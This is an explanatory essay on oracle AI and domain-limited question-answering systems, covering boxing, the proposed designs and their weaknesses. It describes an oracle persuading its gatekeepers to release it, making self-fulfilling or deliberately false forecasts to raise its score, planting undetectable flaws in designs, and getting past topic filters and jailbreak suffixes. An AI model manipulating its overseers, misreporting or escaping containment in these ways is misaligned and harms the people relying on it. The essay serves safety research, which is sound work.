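# Oracle AI and the case for limiting it to a domain

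## The oracle proposal and the argument for limiting its domain

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. It has no robot arms, no bank account and no way to run other machines. A person types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do. Researchers worried about very capable AI took up the idea in the 2000s, hoping to benefit from such a system without letting it act.

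The main paper on the subject is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a journal article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They conclude that an oracle AI "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". They also argue that an oracle that handles only narrow technical questions is relatively safe, provided someone can verify that it is so limited, while one that answers questions about people is probably a general intelligence, with the risks of one.

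### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The worry behind the proposal is superintelligence, which Bostrom, quoted in Wilks (2019), defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains of thought. Wilks explains that "many" matters because computers have long beaten people in single domains, from arithmetic to chess, and nobody considers a fast calculator intelligent. The case for limited oracles depends on the possibility that a machine could be the world's best at fluid dynamics by an enormous margin without being a superintelligence in this sense.

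*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book on superintelligence, describes the types of superintelligent system that he calls castes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may reach far into the future. In the case of malaria, an oracle would describe a vaccine, and people would decide whether to make it. A genie would make the vaccine when someone ordered it to. A sovereign with a standing aim of improving human health might start working on malaria before anyone had mentioned the disease.

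These types overlap. A genie commanded only to answer questions is in practice an oracle, and an oracle that writes step-by-step instructions gives its user much of what a genie would have delivered. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks the types differ in how people can control them but hardly differ in what they ultimately make possible.

An oracle can be boxed, which means isolated so that its answers are its only effect on the outside. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 article, Armstrong imagines a computer without manipulators inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), perhaps in a concrete bunker surrounded by explosives. A genie is poorly suited to boxing because it needs access to the world to do its job. Anyone able to contain a genie that tightly might as well ask it for a blueprint and build what they want themselves.

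Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a subtype of genie and notes that people often assume the box when they speak of one. (The word has an older and unrelated use in computability theory, where an oracle is an imaginary device that solves some class of problem in a single step.)

The claim that the castes can stand in for one another holds only if the oracle can answer nearly anything. An oracle that knows how fluids flow and little else can't write a plan for taking over a company. Boxing takes away a system's direct means of carrying out a dangerous plan but leaves it just as able to think one up. Limiting the domain, so that the system does only some things well, would prevent it from thinking up some of those plans.

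### Why anyone wanted an oracle

In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing list post, Bostrom (2005) found an oracle attractive because its goal seemed easier to write down than that of an AI that would remake the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. His example of an oracle's goal was roughly to find the most accurate answer it can in five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and print ten pages. People could then ask the oracle for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI safely.

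When a correspondent, Michael Wilson, called the oracle Bostrom's preferred option, Bostrom replied that this "might be too strong". Wilson also made an objection that people still raise, that someone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise the world with them as the intermediary. Bostrom granted that whoever could ask the questions would be very powerful and that somebody would have to limit the right to ask. But he thought any group that controlled the first general AI would face that difficulty, whatever kind of AI it built.

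Armstrong used the point about simple goals to argue that people with very different values could agree on what a safe oracle should do. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers libertarians, communists, Kantians, utilitarians, religious groups and neo-Nazis. If each group built an autonomous AI that it considered safe, it would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the results would differ greatly. If the same groups set out to build a safe oracle, Armstrong thinks they would all want an AI that "stayed confined in a box and answered questions accurately". His forum post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* makes the same argument with two people, Hitler and Gandhi, who give the same specification for an oracle.

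To gauge the difference, Armstrong uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A group's values take far more description than the oracle's instructions, which need very little. He infers that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though he adds that nobody needs to take the measure too literally.

An instruction that is short in English can be very long when stated formally. In Armstrong's own discussion of rule-based control, a programmer defining "the oracle" for a machine would have to cover the physical computer, copies of its code, slightly altered copies, other code that behaves in much the same way, and any set of smaller programs that together do what the oracle would. Time is about as hard to define, since a system free to redefine its own clock could evade rules that mention duration.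 "Answer accurately" is also difficult to specify. Still, the argument that an oracle is easier to specify than an autonomous AI probably holds, because an autonomous AI would need many of the same concepts made precise and would also need somebody's values.

One reader of the forum post asked whose questions would be safe to answer, since Hitler's might be about bioweapons. The reply was that people want much the same from their *own* oracle, even though they'd want the other side's to keep quiet. The agreement about design still holds, then, but a well-built oracle may be dangerous to everyone except its owner. Another reader pointed out that "obey my commands" is just as short and that Hitler and Gandhi could both have said it. The reply was that obedience defines a genie, but a *safe* genie would also have to grasp the intention behind a command in unusual cases. The same respondent acknowledged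 that whether a safe genie is harder than a safe oracle is a judgement call. So the argument from agreement gives a decent reason to prefer an oracle to a sovereign, and a weaker one to prefer it to a genie.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, raises a deeper doubt. He had heard the proposal often, and *Dreams of Friendliness* introduces it with sarcasm about how safe it sounds. In the reply that *Superintelligence 15* reproduces, he argues that a machine would need goals even if it only answered questions, contrary to one of the proposal's selling points. People overlook this, he says, because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. But a system that produces superintelligent answers has to decide what to learn, how to think and which answer to pick from a vast space of possible ones. All of that is work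 towards an end, so if he is right, a boxed oracle is still a powerful planner.

Armstrong doesn't think boxing is enough either, because a boxed system can still talk. He considers talk its most dangerous tool because it allows social engineering, which means getting people to do something by persuading, deceiving or pressuring them. Yet in the companion paper he also calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", a much stronger claim than the "might be safer" in his article with Sandberg and Bostrom. The reasoning supports only the weaker claim, since a confined system that people trust and consult about everything could end up with more influence than an unconfined one they watch with suspicion.

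### Oracles limited to one field

If the danger lies in what a very able system can do with its answers, an obvious response is to make it able in fewer things. *Thinking inside the box* considers this against a deliberately thin description of the machine, since its authors wanted their analysis to cover many possible designs. They make three assumptions:

- The oracle runs on a physical substrate that takes up a limited space, such as a computer.
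- Its operators can switch it off without destroying that substrate, and can restart it easily.
- Its background information sits in a separate read-only module, which the operators can connect and disconnect.

No box is possible without the first assumption. The second lets operators reset the system between questions, so that it can't carry a plan from one conversation to the next. The third bears most directly on limiting the domain. If knowledge came in a detachable module, the operators of a physics oracle could leave out psychology and history and have some idea of what was missing. Large language models have no such module. Training stores their knowledge and abilities in the same numerical weights, so no one can detach what they know about people.

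Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an oracle would be relatively safe if it dealt only with technical questions, such as those about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and if this restriction could be verified. They do not extend this argument to human-centred fields such as economics, marketing or politics. An oracle good at those is likely to be general, because the problems are probably AI-complete (so hard that a system able to solve them could also solve the other major problems of AI).

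A *general oracle* can answer questions in nearly any field, while a *domain-limited oracle* answers well in one field and little else. The second term describes what the system can do, so a chatbot instructed to discuss only plumbing is still a general oracle if it could discuss politics well without those instructions.

Simple domain-limited oracles already exist. Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) gives a richer example, treating computer algebra systems as primitive oracles for mathematics. These programs differentiate, integrate, solve equations and manipulate symbols, much as a physicist would with pencil and paper.

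Sarma and Hay also distinguish two meanings of "oracle". In the first, an oracle is a superintelligent system that only answers questions from people. In the second, it is a component that a larger AI system queries for tasks in one field. On their account, a flaw in a mathematics component isn't inherently risky while people use the component only for mathematics. Inside a more general system, the same flaw may be dangerous, because the larger system could exploit it to give people hard-to-verify answers that serve a plan they don't know about. The 2012 argument concerns a narrow oracle of the first kind. It doesn't show that a fluid-dynamics oracle is safe when a general AI agent asks the questions, because the agent supplies whatever abilities the oracle lacks.

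### The argument in five premises

The passage on domain-limited oracles is short, and it compresses several steps. Written out, the argument needs five premises.

1. **A general oracle can do harm through its answers.** Otherwise boxing would be sufficient, and there would be no reason to give up the usefulness of an oracle that can answer anything.
2. **The routes to harm need abilities that a narrow technical oracle lacks.** To manipulate its users, for instance, a system has to predict how they will react to what it tells them.
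3. **Human-centred fields need general ability.** This is why an economics oracle or a marketing oracle gets no credit for having a single subject.
4. **A narrow oracle can be good enough to be worth having.** The 2012 paper leaves this one unstated.
5. **Someone can verify the restriction.** The restriction is the limit that keeps an oracle to its domain, and the claim of relative safety is conditional on being able to check it.

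The claim about safety depends on the first two premises, and the second is easier to challenge. It doesn't have to hold for every harm, because the conclusion is only that the risk is lower. But some harms require no skill with people. A correct and honest answer to a technical question can be dangerous if the person who asked intends to misuse it, and a narrow oracle might be very good at giving such answers.

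The premise about human-centred fields marks where the safe territory ends. If it were false, the case for a Navier–Stokes oracle would be unaffected. Some economics oracles might then turn out to be narrow, but that wouldn't make them safe. A system that forecasts how consumers respond to prices has learned something about how people respond, so it may have some of the abilities that, according to the second premise, a technical oracle lacks. It also isn't always obvious whether a field is human-centred. In their abstract, Sarma and Hay suggest extending their terminology to "physics oracles", "cell biology oracles" and "ethics oracles" without distinguishing among them, but on the 2012 view an ethics oracle belongs with politics.

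The fourth premise understandably went unstated, since people propose machines they think will be useful, but usefulness isn't guaranteed. Arbital lists a system that could safely report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and comments that "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world". A tool can fall far short of that standard and still be well worth building. The commercial standard may be harder to meet. If a general oracle also answers the fluid-dynamics questions better than the specialist does, most customers will buy the general one, so the specialist's safety will protect very few people.

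The argument then depends on verification, because the other four premises could all be true and still leave a developer with no oracle that anybody should trust more than a general one. The difficulty of verification depends on whether the restriction applies to the questions people can ask, the answers the system gives, its knowledge, its skill, or the objective it pursues. An operator can enforce a rule about questions with a filter and confirm it by reading the logs, but the rule leaves the system's abilities unchanged. A limit on knowledge or skill would change those abilities, but verifying it requires showing that an ability is absent, which is much harder than showing that it is present. For example, a system that knows nothing about politics can produce the same transcripts as one that has learned to avoid the subject.

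## How a system that only answers questions can cause harm

The case for limiting an oracle's domain starts from the claim that its answers alone can do harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, find that this danger remains even if the oracle is perfectly contained. An oracle might persuade people to give it power. Its forecasts might bring about the events they describe. It might supply designs with flaws that nobody can find, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off.

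These dangers require different abilities, so limiting the domain would reduce some of them much more than others. Misuse by the owner requires only a good answer. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that, for one class of games, public advice good enough to give a defender her best strategy also reveals the attacker's best strategy.

### Social engineering

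In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong explains why a well-meaning gatekeeper would be poor protection. He pictures the oracle as a committee of extremely persuasive people who work together at high speed. It could appeal to the gatekeeper's altruism by offering a world without poverty or disease. It could also look for each person's weak points and exploit rivalries inside the organisation that runs the oracle.

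Social engineering requires a *human model*, meaning whatever a system has learned that lets it predict human judgement or behaviour. The oracle would also need information about what each person is able to grant it. An oracle with knowledge of fluid dynamics and little else couldn't do this, so limiting the domain removes this danger more clearly than any other.

Yudkowsky tested whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper and earned money by refusing to let him out. Yudkowsky won three of the five games. This is very little evidence about oracles, because one man played the AI every time and the gatekeepers were risking some money, not the release of a real AI. The players also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell which arguments worked or whether they would work on trained guards. The games do count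 against the claim that words alone could never win over a determined person. Beyond that, experiments that measure how well current language models persuade people are a better guide.

Milder manipulation takes much less skill. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that very weak manipulative oracles already exist, such as news aggregators that feed readers stories reinforcing what they already think. Such a program needs only a crude model of people, good enough to predict which stories they will open, and can work without a plan or conversational skill.

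### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some forecasts, which researchers call *performative*, affect the outcomes they predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the examples of inflation forecasts, which affect inflation by changing how consumers behave, and crime forecasts, which affect crime by changing where the police go.

They cause trouble because of how people reward forecasters. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability. Squared error is a common one. If the forecaster announces probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't. If the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty works out as

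*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures how far the announcement is from the true probability, and an honest announcement reduces it to zero. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the event is, which a forecaster normally can't change. But if the announcement changes *q*, the forecaster can improve its score by making the event more predictable.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a bank's depositors read an oracle's forecasts. If the oracle announces a chance of a bank run below 30%, depositors stay fairly calm and the true chance is 20%. If it announces 30% or more, they panic and the true chance is 98%. Forecasts of 20% and 98% would therefore both be accurate, but their expected squared errors differ: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the 98% forecast. An oracle that chooses the forecast with the lowest expected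 error will announce 98%, and the bank will almost certainly fail. Anyone who later compared the forecast with the outcome would find nothing wrong with the forecast.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call an accurate announcement of this kind a *fixed point*: the forecast still matches the forecaster's beliefs after people have heard it. Their own bank has a smoother response. If the newspaper's AI announces *p*, the true chance of a run becomes

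*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9),

which gives fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, the expected penalties at those points are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But announcing 100% makes the true chance 94.6% and brings the expected penalty down to 0.054. So the best-scoring announcement is false as well as harmful, even though three accurate ones are available.

This problem extends beyond squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where some other announcement scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best announcement is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design rules that bring the best announcement as close to a fixed point as one likes, provided the forecast's influence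 is bounded. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that does not. A rule that ensured only accuracy would not protect my invented bank's depositors, because the announcement that ruins them is accurate.

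A trained system might come to favour performative forecasts without anyone intending it, and Hudson lists ways this could happen. The system might search through possible announcements and pick the one with the best expected score. It might learn only from historical data, where its forecasts changed nothing, and then keep the same habits in a setting where its forecasts affect events. Developers or markets might also keep the forecasters with the best records and drop the rest. In that last case the system needs no model of people, because a forecaster that happens to lean towards self-fulfilling alarms will tend to be kept.

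An oracle can score better by lying when people use its forecasts to choose between options. This applies even to a technical oracle, which looks safer because its forecasts don't change how air flows over a wing. Hudson describes an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that works just as well in engineering. An engineer wants the alloy more likely to pass a test, and alloy A has a 50% chance while alloy B has 25%. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, and only the alloy that the engineer tries counts. If the oracle reports honestly, the engineer picks A and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the engineer picks B and never discovers the lie, because A goes untested. The expected score rises to −0.56 because B's failure is easier to predict.

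To gain from this lie, the oracle only has to predict that the engineer will pick the alloy with the higher number. That takes very little modeling of people, and a narrow technical oracle might well be capable of it. The second premise of the argument for limited domains is that the routes to harm need abilities a technical oracle lacks. This premise is weaker here than it is for social engineering.

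Hudson's remedy is to use several predictors and score each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the engineer towards a predictable alloy, because that makes the others' task easier too. If one predictor understates how good alloy A is, another can forecast A accurately, lead the engineer to choose it and score higher by the difference in accuracy. Hudson proves that with at least two predictors, and an engineer who judges each option by its most favourable forecast, every equilibrium leads to the option the engineer would really prefer. The main proof assumes that all the predictors have the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment, so it's unclear how well this would work with real systems that have different information.

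### Hidden flaws and dependence

Armstrong also warns that an oracle could offer brilliant technology containing "poison pills" that nobody can detect. For example, it might design a chip that does everything users asked for but also does something else under conditions that no test reproduces.

Planting such a flaw takes more engineering skill than the reviewers have, and some idea of how they check designs. It also takes a goal beyond answering the question, since an accidental flaw is unlikely to lie dormant until it is useful to the oracle. A narrow technical oracle could have the engineering skill, but it would probably lack the knowledge of the world needed to turn a flawed chip into any wider advantage. Limiting the domain therefore helps, but less than it does against persuasion, and it does nothing about accidental mistakes that reviewers can't find. Armstrong's warning is a conjecture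 about systems far more capable than their reviewers, and he doesn't support it with a real case.

An oracle that gives good answers for long enough could become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did. This could happen even if the oracle had no purpose and no model of humans. Such dependence does little damage by itself, but it takes away the remedy for every other failure. *Thinking inside the box* assumes that operators can switch the oracle off, but an off switch is useless if pressing it would wreck the economy. A specialist oracle could create the same dependence, at least within its field, but people would probably find it easier to escape because they could still use other tools and experts. A society that relied on one general oracle for every kind of question would have to replace all of that expertise at once.

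### Whether an answerer needs goals

An oracle would deliberately persuade people or plant flaws only if it were pursuing something. Yudkowsky holds that it must be, because it has to direct its own thinking. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he adds that the goal of answering questions leads to subgoals, such as improving the system's own code. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the community site LessWrong, describes an extreme case in which an oracle works out that it could answer more accurately if it turned all the matter outside its box into computing hardware.

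Yudkowsky argues that an oracle can't be made safe by adding a goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, because no physical machine can satisfy that goal. A running computer moves electrons and spins drives, which has tiny effects outside the machine, so a total ban rules out every option and gives the oracle no guidance. Somebody would have to specify which effects count, and he thinks this is a large part of the original problem of building a safe AI. Calling the system an answerer doesn't remove that difficulty, though he doesn't claim that an oracle is impossible to build.

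Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed in 2012 and defended "tool AI", software that works out an answer and shows it to a person without acting on it. Companies have strong reasons to turn such tools into agents, but that is a separate question from whether a tool has goals of its own.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". A chess program searches an enormous number of moves for a good one, and that search counts as a goal in Yudkowsky's sense. The search covers only positions on the board, so it never includes ways to distract the opponent. The danger comes from searching over the effects of giving an answer, or over ways of getting more hardware, and Yudkowsky's argument shows only that a powerful question-answering system must search well, not that its search must cover these things.

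*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictor that stays within such limits. It is *myopic*, meaning it makes each output the best prediction it can and never distorts an early output to make later predictions easier. It wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer unless it was predicting the behaviour of an agent that would. Myopia doesn't solve the bank-run problem, though. The oracle in that example considers only its score on one question, and it still scores best by announcing the run, because its calculation includes the effect of its own announcement.

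Developers can't tell what kind of system they have just from knowing how they trained it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a language model trained to predict text could be a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, or a deceptive agent trying to gain power, among other possibilities. So Yudkowsky hasn't shown that a question-answering system must have dangerous goals, but developers can't assume that it lacks them.

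### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build an answerer without such goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose combining a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilities for answers. They want scientists to use it for research and developers to use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's proposed action might do. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the system can make its predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. Bengio and colleagues also mention limiting an AI's knowledge to one domain as a way to reduce risk, but Scientist AI is meant to be general.

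Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the proposal into a formal argument. They trace the danger to goals that AI systems pick up in training without anyone specifying them, both from imitating people who have goals and from rewards for pleasing evaluators. Two features of their design are meant to prevent this:

- **Separating claims from facts.** Most text enters the training data as a record that someone said something. The system learns "this author wrote that the drug works" and separately estimates whether the drug works, so it has less reason to imitate the author.
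- **Consequence-invariant training.** Training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Developers may not even choose between versions of the model by how well they did after deployment, since that would favour versions that steer events.

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability even behind a guardrail. The theorem groups all possible predictors by how far they fall short of the ideal. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. With invented numbers, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

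This is reassuring only to the extent that *C* and *R* are small, and the case for that is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues argue that a large harm would require the predictor to call many dangerous things safe in a coordinated way, that few predictors would do this by chance, and that nothing in training directly favours them. Even if training produced an unintended inner planner, they argue, it would still have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which would usually make it less accurate. But they acknowledge that such a planner might hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations, and they haven't fully solved that problem.

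The argument also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of agents that other people build around the predictor. It sets out requirements for sorting claims from facts, but no finished method for doing so. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls, which seems right for now. Scientist AI makes a goal-free answerer look more plausible than Yudkowsky suggested, but it is still a design, and its crucial assumptions need testing.

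### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke instead assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would escape if doing so increased its reward. They then look for reward rules under which escaping wouldn't increase it. Neither of their two designs limits what the oracle knows.

The *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random event with a small probability decides whether to erase the answer. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote. If there is an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer against it. The rule is

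reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. Influencing a reader earns nothing, because whenever there is a reader the reward is already fixed at zero. The best policy is to report what *F* would be if nobody saw the answer.

In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 20% when nobody hears a forecast. Announcing 98% now gives an expected squared error of about 0.77, compared with 0.16 for announcing 20%, so the oracle can no longer reduce its expected error by starting a panic.

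The drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 with no published prediction therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for answers that were erased before anyone read them, but not for published ones. An accurate public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, which a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give.

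The rule also has practical limits. The result must be measurable automatically, in a way the oracle can't tamper with. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure. The operators also mustn't respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict what happens after people read the second one's answer. And the rule controls the oracle's incentives, which helps only if training produces a system that pursues the reward. Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI can learn a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour until deployment.

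### The low-bandwidth oracle

A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a fixed list of answers that its operators consider safe. In the extreme case it can only answer "yes" or "no", and it's hard to see how it could persuade anyone to release it with either word. If the operators can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm, they can allow any shorter message.

The reward depends on how good the choice turns out to be. For a question about which company's shares will do best next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

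reward = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the rank of the chosen one. With five companies, picking the best performer earns 1, the second best earns 0.75 and the worst earns 0. The reward must cover one answer at a time. An oracle that could gain from a whole series of answers might give harmless ones that add up to something dangerous.

The design can handle questions with no obvious right answer. For example, a funder deciding which research project to support could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. People can judge subjectively how much better it did.

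But people do read these answers, so limiting the oracle to a list of answers doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the only permitted answers about the bank are "20%" and "98%", the oracle still does best by saying "98%". The design avoids this problem only when hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Questions about share prices may not meet this condition, since investors may buy whatever the oracle names.

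Keeping answers short for safety also limits what people can learn, and splitting a longer answer between oracles can undo that safety. Suppose the longest safe message is five bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could supply five bits each. This is safe if the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can't, the oracles might give halves that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

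Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles work best for forecasts and choices, but an engineer who wants a new turbine needs an original design. A counterfactual oracle could propose one only if an automatic system could build and test the designs that are erased before anyone reads them. A low-bandwidth oracle could only pick from designs that people already had. A long, original answer is useful only if someone reads it, so neither approach offers much protection for the technical work that a domain-limited oracle is supposed to do.

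## Five ways to limit an oracle to a domain

A developer who wants an oracle that deals only with mathematics could limit it in five ways. She could refuse questions about other subjects, withhold answers about other subjects, train the system only on mathematical texts, build it to be good at mathematics and bad at everything else, or reward it in training only for solving mathematical problems. People might call any of these systems a mathematics oracle, but some of them could still be very good at other tasks, such as writing campaign speeches.

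### What each restriction leaves untouched

A *restriction on questions* screens each question before it reaches the oracle. An operator might put a classifier in front of a general language model and admit only questions the classifier labels as mathematics. This takes little effort, but it does not change the model's abilities, and the reply to an admitted question can contain anything.

A *restriction on answers* checks what comes out. The low-bandwidth oracle's fixed list is the strictest version. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a looser one that allows free text. Their motivating example is a health chatbot that declines to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters to the request. To prevent this, they pair a large general model, which proposes an answer, with a small "guide" model trained only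 on text from the permitted field. The system releases the answer *y* to a prompt *x* only if

log₂ [*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*,

where *L* and *G* are the probabilities that the large model and the guide give to the answer, *N* is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and *k* sets how strict the check is. After *T* failed attempts the system declines to answer. Whatever the prompt, the chance of releasing a particular answer is then at most 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*). The guide never reads the prompt, so no trick in the wording can change its verdict.

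As an example with invented numbers, suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, with *k* = 2 and *T* = 4. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 0.2, the bound is about 5%, which is high for one exact string of words. If it gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 4 in 10²⁸. The gap between the two bounds grows quickly with the length of the answer.

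But the guarantee covers only one exact answer at a time, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many off-topic answers to add up the bounds for all of them. They look at the worst case in a finite sample instead. A further problem for an oracle is that the general model still writes every answer. If it chose ordinary mathematical prose for its effect on the reader, the guide would probably let the answer through.

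With a *restriction on knowledge*, the developer changes the system itself, usually by leaving whole subjects out of its training data. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that such limits can hold even when nobody understands the system's inner workings. A system may infer some things that nobody told it, but one that learned physics but no language could not infer the contents of a Wikipedia article, however much physics it learned.

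This doesn't limit the system's ability to reason and learn. If a system trained only on mathematics could also learn from long documents, a user could paste in a psychology textbook and ask for help with a persuasive letter. Drexler points out that designers can separate performing a task from lasting learning, so the system needn't remember the textbook afterwards, but it would still have the textbook while writing the letter.

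A *restriction on skill* limits what the system can do well, regardless of how people phrase their questions or which documents they supply. Such a system would still write a poor letter even if it were given the textbook. People could still misuse the system or connect it to a more general one.

Finally, a *restriction on the objective* limits what training rewards. Drexler's example is machine translation, which only turns one string of text into another, but doing it well takes knowledge of people's motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects. He considers this combination of a narrow task and broad knowledge safe, and uses it to argue that a system's task can be well bounded even when its knowledge isn't. Language models are a more extreme case. Predicting the next word is a very narrow objective, yet training on it has produced systems that can discuss almost anything.

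Drexler argues that a narrow task will produce narrow skills. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, he says, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, because off-task abilities use computing power and strong optimisation will remove them. This is plausible when a developer builds a system from scratch and training penalises it for its size. It is much less plausible when a company adapts a general model, because the model already has the general abilities and the company saves little by removing them.

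### Four systems that look narrow

Computer algebra systems, which Sarma and Hay treat as primitive oracles for mathematics, are narrow in nearly every sense. One of the earliest, Martinus Veltman's *Schoonschip*, did calculations in quantum field theory. In these systems, the user types an expression, and the program applies procedures that people wrote and prints the result. Modern packages include programming languages, so a user could write a program about elections in one, but would have to supply all its information about voters.

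AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure predictor from the AI company DeepMind, shows that a learned system can be narrow too. It takes a sequence of amino acids (the units of a protein) and predicts the positions of the atoms in the folded protein, with a confidence estimate. Its developers trained it on protein sequences and known structures. Nobody can inspect how it makes predictions line by line, as they could with computer algebra, but it can't take in a question about politics, and its training wouldn't help it answer one.

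The third system is a general language model behind a filter that lets through only mathematics, and the fourth is a general model that its developers have *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on one field. The table compares all four systems against the five restrictions.

| System | Questions | Answers | Knowledge | Skill | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer algebra system | Formal expressions | Formal results | What programmers wrote in | Mathematics | None learned |
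| AlphaFold 2 | Amino-acid sequences | Atomic positions | Proteins | Structure prediction | Accurate structures |
| General model behind a mathematics filter | Mathematics, if the filter works | Any text | Very broad | Very broad | Broad |
| General model fine-tuned on one field | Any text | Any text | Very broad | Very broad | Narrow, but only in the last stage |

Someone who read only the filtered model's transcripts would see pages of mathematics, as they would with a computer algebra system. The fine-tuned model can be just as misleading, because its name and advertising describe the field its developers added, but it still has its original abilities.

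*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) supports this with measurements of a version of Google's general model Gemma 4 fine-tuned on medicine. On a hard set of health questions, the model's score for handling emergency referrals rose from about 32 to 53. Its scores outside medicine barely moved, so it is still a general model. It gained 3.2 points on graduate-level science questions and 0.6 on a mathematics test, and lost between 1 and 2.7 points on three tests of following instructions and using software tools.

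Developers often want a specialized model to keep its general abilities. Google's translation researchers made TranslateGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 3, and according to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), 30% of the data in the first stage was generic instruction-following material. They included it to keep the model from overfitting to translation and to preserve its general ability to follow instructions. In Drexler's race car analogy, specialization strips out what the task doesn't need, but here the designers deliberately kept it. The extra training contained no images, yet the largest version became better at translating text inside pictures, with its error score falling from 2.03 to 1.58. The recommended prompt tells the model to produce only the translation, so in normal use it looks like just a translator.

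### Why a question filter is the weakest restriction

A filter judges questions by their form or topic, and people can change both without changing what they want to know. Imagine a political campaign that wants to decide which message to send to each voter. It could ask the oracle to

maximise Σ *p*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*, *j*), subject to Σ *c*(*j*) *x*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *B*,

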